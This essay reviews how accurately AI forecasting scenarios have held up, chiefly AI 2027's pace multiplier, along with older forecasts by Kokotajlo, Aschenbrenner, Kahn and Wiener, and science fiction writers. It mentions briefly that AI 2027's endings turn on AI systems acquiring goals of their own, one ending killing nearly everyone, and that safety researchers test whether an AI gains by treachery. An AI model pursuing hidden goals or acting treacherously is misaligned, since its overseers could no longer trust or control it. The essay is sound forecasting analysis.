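Other matches in the review are looser. In the May 2027 chapter, the company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers". FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not cross certain lines. A federal judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch acknowledges that individual employees differ from a whole company, but still thinks the political logic is the same. A less sympathetic grader could call it a miss, since the government and the leading company mostly grow closer in the story. FutureSearch says a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate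 because it can't measure how many details were right or how close they were.

Hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, makes such judgments harder. In a 1975 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

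Hindsight can bias a grader for or against a scenario. A grader who knows about Mythos will find sentences in AI 2027 that seem to predict it, and may not notice how many other events those sentences would have fitted. One who has used coding agents every day for a year may think anybody could have predicted them, and give the scenario too little credit.

Counting how many of a scenario's claims came true gives easy claims as much credit as hard ones. AI 2027, for example, describes companies training a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour, which its authors concede was already true when they published. Comparing forecasters' Brier scores does take difficulty into account. If a forecaster is certain of a claim and it comes true, she beats forecasters who gave it a 95% chance by only 0.0025, but beats those who gave it 10% by 0.81.

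### How fast is the story happening?

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to grade their scenario by how quickly the real world is moving through it. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and if so estimate the speed of real progress relative to the scenario. They call the result a pace of progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress is as fast as the scenario described, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

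In the simplest case, the multiplier is the time the scenario took to reach some point, divided by the time the real world took. AI 2027 has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. On this measure, the multiplier was 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found a much better match. It concluded that nearly everything the scenario described for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had taken about six months in reality, so events were moving at 0.83 times the scenario's pace. The post noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

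In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that progress on measurable quantities was running at roughly 65% of the described pace, with a great deal of variation between them, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
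| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The authors had to choose how to average a list like this to get 65%. They sorted 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Without the categories, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

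The gap arises because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew nearly as fast as the scenario described. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only about 0.53 to produce a mean of 0.75:

(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.53

The authors argue that computing power deserves less weight because they are most uncertain about how capable an AI a given amount of it will produce. This is a good reason, but the reduced weight also lowered their grade.

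### A mistake in a graph

METR's time horizon for coding tasks was the measure most relevant to the dates in AI 2027. In the February grading, the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve the authors had displayed on their website.

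The measurements of AI were the same in both cases, but the graders took different lines to be the prediction. The scenario was slightly too cautious when judged by one line and about 50% too fast when judged by the other (1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.5).

The choice has a large effect on the dates. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after April 2025. At a pace of 1.04, it would arrive after about 22 months, in February 2027. At 0.66, it would arrive after almost 35 months, in about February 2028. The authors think the model they built later in 2025 would have given a pace between the two.

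It is fair to judge the authors by the graph that readers saw in April 2025, but the corrected line is a better test of the model behind the scenario.

### Moving the dates

Once they have a multiplier, the authors use it to stretch the rest of the story:

real date = April 2025 + (months since April 2025 in the story ÷ pace)

AI 2027's takeoff runs from January to December 2027 (months 21 to 32). At a pace of 0.65, it would run from about December 2027 to May 2029 (months 32 to 49). The table repeats the calculation for other paces.

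| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |

The formula lengthens both the wait for the takeoff and the takeoff itself, so at a pace of 0.65 an 11-month takeoff lasts 17 months. It isn't obvious that the takeoff should lengthen, because slow progress in 2025 may have little bearing on how fast research would go once AI systems were doing most of it. The formula also assumes a steady pace. AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

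A pace below 1 also doesn't mean that AI progressed more slowly than the authors expected. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", because most of the team expected slower progress. AI 2027 reaches AGI about two and a half years after publication. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at the time was 2028, which implies a pace of roughly 0.77 (2.5 ÷ 3.25) if we take the middle of the year. Lifland's median was 2031, which implies a pace of roughly 0.4. A measured pace of 0.65 was therefore a little slower than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

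### What other forecasters said

Comparing a scenario with predictions that other people made at the same time corrects for much of the hindsight problem, because those people did not know the outcome either. The comparison also shows which questions were hard.

For example, AI 2027 overestimated SWE-bench scores, but so did most people. In a survey at the start of 2025, forecasters predicted a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while AI 2027's revenue forecast was much closer.

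Todd compared a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics around 2054. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

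Todd's judgment that AI 2027 was one of the most accurate forecasts isn't fully independent, because it rests partly on the authors' own finding that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The comparison is also limited in what it can prove, since the slowest forecasts would have looked best if AI progress had stalled in 2025. Revenue, test scores and computing power tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster who was right about all three may have made only one good guess, about the overall speed.

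Detailed scenarios are easier to grade than forecasts that predict only an end point. Readers could start checking AI 2027 within months of its publication. Anthropic, by contrast, predicted only that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it should have been more precise and included intermediate steps. The post has to work out what Anthropic meant before the claim can be tested.

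### Regrading in 2026

The gradings became more favourable over 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their February post, raising their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. In August, a fuller regrading in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%.

Some of the change came from new data and some from new methods. The August grading dropped the mid-2025 predictions about test scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. This makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it also removed the SWE-bench prediction, one of the scenario's clearest misses, from the average. The August figure is therefore not a grade for the whole scenario.

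The biggest error in August was about public opinion. The scenario predicted that many more people would name AI as an important issue, but the survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They suspect they chose a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may well be right, but if forecasters could replace a measure whenever they disliked the result, no result could show that they were wrong.

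The written predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The authors thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. AI Futures Project said it would probably have heard if this had happened. But the story's claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the roughly seven-month gap the authors found. They also withdrew their claim that the leading company would be protected against professional criminal gangs, because they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was secure against AI agents.

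### The end of 2026

The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 are now almost due.

| Measure | AI 2027's pace, end of 2026 | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion at Anthropic in September |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | 1.9 times | About 1.7 times for all of Anthropic's AI progress |
| 80% coding time horizon, from the model | About three working weeks | Roughly 6 hours |

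Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, which had $38 billion for September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Anthropic passed the scenario's December figure three months early, so the pace on this measure is at least 20 ÷ 17, or about 1.2. The scenario also has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion by the end of the year. Valuations lagged well behind revenue in the February grading, although Lifland later thought they had roughly caught up by the spring.

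The speed-up of research is harder to grade because graders must estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. In February the authors judged this part of the scenario to be well behind schedule. AI 2027 had assumed that AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025, but the authors lowered their estimate of that starting point after a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

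This change makes the pace look very slow even if the speed-up has grown as fast as predicted. Suppose a forecast has the speed-up rising from 20% to 40% in a year, and it really rises from 2% to 22%. The growth is the same, but after a year the real figure has only just passed the forecast's starting point, so the measured pace is close to zero. One of the authors wrote in reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that AI 2027 had arguably been graded "unfairly harshly" as a result.

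New evidence came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the results of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7 times.

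The scenario's 1.9 covers only software research, while METR's 1.9 covers the improvement of models as a whole, which also depends on computing power. Suppose software and computing power each normally contribute half of progress. If AI speeds up only the software half, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). On those assumptions, Anthropic had already overtaken the scenario.

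But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Reports from Anthropic's staff are no more reliable. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast unless bottlenecks cancel most of the gain or the staff are overestimating.

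Outsiders can't check the calculation behind the scenario's most important number because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics were already worried about METR's reliance on Anthropic's cooperation.

Time horizons point the other way. The typical model run that closely matched reality in February reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted 6 hours, a twentieth of that, and thought in October that his prediction was on track. The run was superexponential, and such curves can stay close to the data for a year and then rise far above it. The February figure of 1.04 was accurate, but it did little to show that this could happen.

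Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even measured time horizons overstate what AI can do, because test tasks are tidier than real work. Comparing the AI 2027 curve with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam finds that the real tasks are much shorter and that the gap widened between June and October. Naam also calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate". AI 2027 can be ahead on revenue and far behind on the length of task that AI can handle, so any single figure for its pace is hard to interpret.

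### The authors change their minds

The authors have also revised their forecasts four times in a year. These forecasts include probabilities, so ordinary scoring rules will apply once the outcomes are known.

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026).

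In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one.

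The table shows the authors' median dates for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August the authors had two new ways to estimate a date, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that automated coding would need a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

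All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors more confident, though they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. Kokotajlo also moved the final date a month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace described in AI 2027. Since he used the scenario as evidence for the forecast, later grades of the two will not be independent.

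The August forecasts are precise enough to score. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland gave a little over 50%. If it arrives by then, Kokotajlo's Brier score will be 0.01 and Lifland's a little under 0.25. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo will score 0.81 and Lifland a little over 0.25. But the forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make them impossible to grade. The authors had not made clear before August whether this condition applied.

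The most dramatic revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose subtitle begins "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", responded mainly to METR's report. It calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 put the world five months ahead of AI 2027. Since the scenario had been published nineteen months earlier, this means events had moved at about 1.26 times its pace. The same measure had been behind the scenario in February.

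All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Earlier, Lifland's median for its arrival had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

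Lifland and colleagues tried several methods and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They got the earliest date by keeping only the simulations from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and few did. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible.

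The same news raised the grade of the 2025 scenario and lowered that of the 2026 model, which the authors had built to correct the scenario's mistakes. They may have overcorrected then and may be overreacting now, since their forecast dates have moved by years in both directions within 12 months. Updating a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but swings this large suggest that their medians need wide margins of error.

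In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks people who were surprised by METR's report should have changed their minds months earlier, and that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Right on time, for the wrong reasons

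The pace multiplier measures how much faster or slower events are moving than in the story, on the assumption that they follow the same path. It doesn't measure errors about how one event leads to another. If companies automated coding in March 2027, as AI 2027 describes, the multiplier would be 1. But the rest of the story would be wrong if AI research then failed to speed up much because experiments took as long as ever.

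AI 2027 has OpenBrain 3–9 months ahead of its competitors, but in February the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at 0–2 months. A reader asked how they could grade this lead without naming the leader, since different companies were ahead in different areas. The authors had combined several companies into one, using OpenAI's revenue and an Anthropic model's SWE-bench score. Such a composite always does at least as well as any real company.

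Progress may also have come by a different route from the one in the scenario. The authors estimated in February that no leading company had carried out a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, although they were very unsure. If so, AI had stayed fairly close to the scenario's pace without the larger training runs in the scenario.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a similar objection to the November forecasts. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually accept that AI may speed up AI research, but think that obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data will slow progress in other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's report has no bearing on that disagreement. Someone who doubted in October that automated AI research would soon lead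 to superintelligence should therefore doubt it just as much in December.

A numerical example shows how little early success may say about the later chapters. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that the AI 2027 view of the future is broadly right and 70% to a view in which AI spreads slowly and stays under control. Suppose also that the events of 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance of happening under the first view and 60% under the second. The reader should now give the first view about 36%:

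0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36

The increase is small because most of what happened was likely under both views. If those events had had only a 10% chance under the second view, the answer would be 77%. Kokotajlo and the proponents of "normal technology" have agreed that AI would remain normal until strong AGI arrives, which suggests the smaller increase is closer to the truth. Revenue and research speed-ups far above the slower view's forecasts would justify a larger increase.

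Nobody can yet grade the endings. They depend on whether powerful AI systems acquire goals of their own, whether their makers notice and what governments then do, and the story reaches these events only in 2027. Grading will be awkward even afterwards. If governments slow the race because of such warnings, the racing ending won't happen, whether or not it was correct about the danger. Nearly everyone dies in one ending and humanity survives in the other, so most outcomes will resemble one of them. Graders would need to know how likely the authors thought each ending was, and the story doesn't include those probabilities.

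## How well have earlier scenarios held up?

Some older descriptions of the future cover periods that have already ended, so graders can check them in full. The longest-range ones are mostly lists of predictions with little story to connect them. They are still a useful place to start because they show how much a forecaster's record depends on the subject and on who grades the predictions.

### Predicting the year 2000

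In 1900, the engineer John Watkins made 28 predictions about the next hundred years. Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, counts eight of them (29%) as at least somewhat correct. He graded leniently. For example, he gave Watkins credit for predicting that better medicine would make the average American two inches taller, although the same sentence wrongly put life expectancy at fifty. Watkins also foresaw telephones that could call anywhere and cameras that could send pictures around the world. Most of his other predictions were wrong, including strawberries as large as apples, cities with no traffic at street level, and the loss of three letters from English.

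Robin Hanson, thinking of the broad picture, had cited Watkins as evidence that people can forecast the distant future. Alexander instead counted Watkins's claims and found that the correct ones usually named a technology slightly beyond what already existed.

Hanson also cited Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% passed, meaning their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

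About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field had more than about half right. If computing made up a ninth of the list, the other eight fields averaged about 41%. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could extend a trend. There was no such trend for human hibernation, which got some of the worst ratings.

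In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) accepts Albright's grades but thinks that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates in their main list of 100 innovations. Although this alone could mean merely that they gave most of the items a good chance, they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities of about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given the main 100 higher probabilities.

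Someone who gives 90% to each of 100 forecasts and sees 45 come true has an average Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better). Giving every item 50% would have scored 0.25. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to say whether anyone else would have done better.

### Are futurists any good?

People who expect AI to transform the world often hear that long-range predictions always fail. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky tried to test this claim on people who were not famous for making accurate predictions. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and commissioned Arb Research, a small research company, to find and score predictions in their non-fiction.

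Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It scored each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, and the last column gives the percentages with those cases counted as wrong.

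| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concluded that Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke were mediocre forecasters as a group but far from hopeless. He was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, not counting an ambiguous one. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up the work for Arb similarly: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

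The programmer and blogger Dan Luu reached a harsher verdict the same year. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as worded. Only three had made enough clear, checkable predictions to get a percentage. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10% (8 of 79).

Part of the gap arises because the two samples contain different people, but scoring can also make a large difference, as Kurzweil's record shows. An often-repeated article credits him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that the article cites and found 7% accuracy.

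Karnofsky relied on two assessments in which volunteers graded predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Among the predictions for 2009, the volunteers found about as many true as false. *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong's report on the results, calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging his own record. Among the predictions for 2019, false outnumbered true by almost three to one. Luu objected that this ratio comes from adding up every vote, even though volunteers could skip questions. If we average the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 come out as "true".

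Luu also thinks Arb was too generous. Arb counted Asimov's remark that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest" as correct, though it could hardly have turned out wrong. Luu would not have counted it as a prediction, and would count near misses as misses. But Luu concedes that the science fiction writers would still score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

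Graders can disagree even when they use the same rule. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model apply Arb's three-way scoring to an article by Asimov. The model and Arb's graders gave the same score to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had identified, and the model was generally harsher.

Karnofsky also asked whether thoughtful people can say anything non-obvious about the distant future and sometimes be right, while Luu asked which forecasting methods deserve trust. A 45% hit rate is excellent if informed people at the time would have given each claim a 10% chance, but it shows no skill if they would have given each a 50% chance. Arb rated the claims' difficulty to account for this, but its scorers had to guess, decades later, how surprising each claim had once been.

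I find Luu's stricter scoring more useful for deciding whether to rely on a forecaster, though Karnofsky's evidence shows that the distant future is not completely unpredictable.

### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is a more direct test of detailed AI scenarios, because it has a chapter for each year and nearly all of those years are over. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, took 35 predictions from the first three chapters and graded them on Arb's scale.

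| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Overall, 54% of Kokotajlo's predictions were fully right, but the share falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. If we leave out ambiguous cases, as Karnofsky did, Kokotajlo was right 73% of the time and Asimov 44%. The comparison is unfair to Asimov, whose predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

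The story includes two of the best-known events of 2022 but puts both too late. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had put this in 2024. An AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, that same autumn, three years earlier than in the story. He was right that excitement about AI would build during 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of that year.

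One of the most impressive correct predictions is in the chapter on 2023, where Kokotajlo wrote that AI models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and would earn this back within a year or so. Collier points out in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion by the end of 2023. Few people expected this in 2021. Kokotajlo said he had extended existing trends in model size.

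The 2024 chapter is the weakest of the three. In it, the chip shortage eases because the industry has built many new factories. Seven actually opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. Excitement about chatbots also fades in the chapter, because nearly everyone who might want one already has one. Kokotajlo's estimate of the largest training run was good. He put it at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed to a real model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁵.

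Two reviewers disagreed about his claim that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and the word "substantially" is vague enough to allow both readings. The LessWrong grader listed the claim among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

Kokotajlo's account of 2025 holds up well on what AI companies did and less well on how they did it. He wrote that making models bigger would no longer be the exciting part, and that companies would instead run them for longer before they answered and arrange them in "bureaucracies", in which AI systems call on one another and check one another's work. Developers now call these agent frameworks. He expected companies to get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research, and he told Collier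 that his prediction about training was "totally wrong". He also correctly expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and then to argue over the confusing results.

The 2026 chapter opens with the age of the AI assistant, which has arrived. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and the real number is higher. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but they mostly don't, because processing the images costs too much for what it would earn. His story had AI propaganda and censorship eventually dividing Western liberals and conservatives into separate internets built by different companies, which hasn't happened.

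Kokotajlo told Collier that the propaganda might be as widespread as he had feared but unnoticed, or might barely exist. He accepted that he was probably wrong about it overall. He also explained that in 2021 technology companies seemed to be siding with the political left in their moderation decisions, and he had extrapolated that trend too. Companies then moderated less, and some of their leaders switched to supporting Donald Trump. A political trend that has lasted a few years is a much weaker basis for a forecast than decades of measured progress in computing.

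The LessWrong grader had a similar impression, that the specific technical claims were more accurate than those about society and that the story underrated what AI would be able to do. For example, in the 2024 chapter, AI systems that write notes to themselves while working tend to drift into gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through hard problems by writing such notes.

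When Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he said of Kokotajlo's earlier story, "He got it all right", and then listed some exceptions. That was an exaggeration, since seven of 35 predictions were wrong, but the record is still very good for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is more an argument than a story, but it sets out a dated sequence of events in which models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, an intelligence explosion follows within about two years, and the American government starts its own project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028.

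One reader keeps a public scorecard of the essay. At the two-year mark in mid-2026, it listed three of eight major claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

The claims that are on track mostly extend existing trends. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and better algorithms to each contribute half an order of magnitude of progress a year, for a combined tenfold annual gain. A 2025 audit roughly supported this, though individual models were up to a factor of about three above or below his projection. Investment has grown even faster than he projected. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year.

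He also sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026 an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum called this his clearest miss, since even the most generous count was $60 billion. A reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two with three months to go didn't seem that bad. The reader had a point, because AI revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, and at that rate it would go from $60 billion to $100 billion in about four months.

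OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July, so the forecast was about right if their figures are combined. If a single company has to reach $100 billion, the forecast was still wrong in December. Anthropic's November securities filing reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

The only claim the scorecard rates "wrong" is that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a durable lead through secret algorithms. In mid-2026 the best open models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, were about three to six months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper. In December the best open models are still Chinese and some months behind, so they have not faded.

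This verdict also depends on how we read the claim. The best models are still closed, as Aschenbrenner expected, and some readers of the scorecard thought their lead was large enough to matter. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's main policy advice, to guard AI companies' secrets as a matter of national security, relies on it. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, security gives the United States a short lead rather than lasting control. Some American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If they are right, the Chinese companies did less of the work themselves, but the American lead is no safer.

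The predicted race with China is harder to grade. Chinese companies are more competitive than they were in 2024. But a commenter on the March evaluation argued that China was spending little compared with the United States, and that its government had discouraged imports of Nvidia chips, which would be surprising if China were racing to AGI.

The claim that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027 is still open, but it looks stronger than it did in the summer because the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect this too. The scorecard's author and the March evaluator both had Claude gather much of the evidence, so their agreement should count for less than if each had done the research personally.

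### Forecasters who wrote no story

To learn whether writing a scenario improves forecasts, we need to compare scenario writers with people who forecast the same period without writing one. The survey from the start of 2025 is the closest comparison available. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected answers from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Besides the SWE-bench forecast, which was too high, the median answers included the following:

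| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
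| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on test scores, apart from Cybench, and badly on money and public opinion. Kokotajlo's 2021 story shows much the same pattern. The forecasters' median estimates of the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians have an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time.

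AI 2027 came much closer on revenue, but it was published in April 2025 with newer figures, while the survey gave respondents a revenue total that used OpenAI's figure for August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct total was $6.4 billion, and even 3-fold growth from there would have given only $19.2 billion. The outdated number therefore accounts for only part of the error.

The scenario and the survey both overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because the same kind of people took part in both. Half of the survey's forecasters expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their outlook was much closer to that of AI 2027 than to the public's. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether writing a story improves a forecast, but it does show that people with this outlook can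 predict test scores a year ahead without one.

### The scenarios nobody remembers

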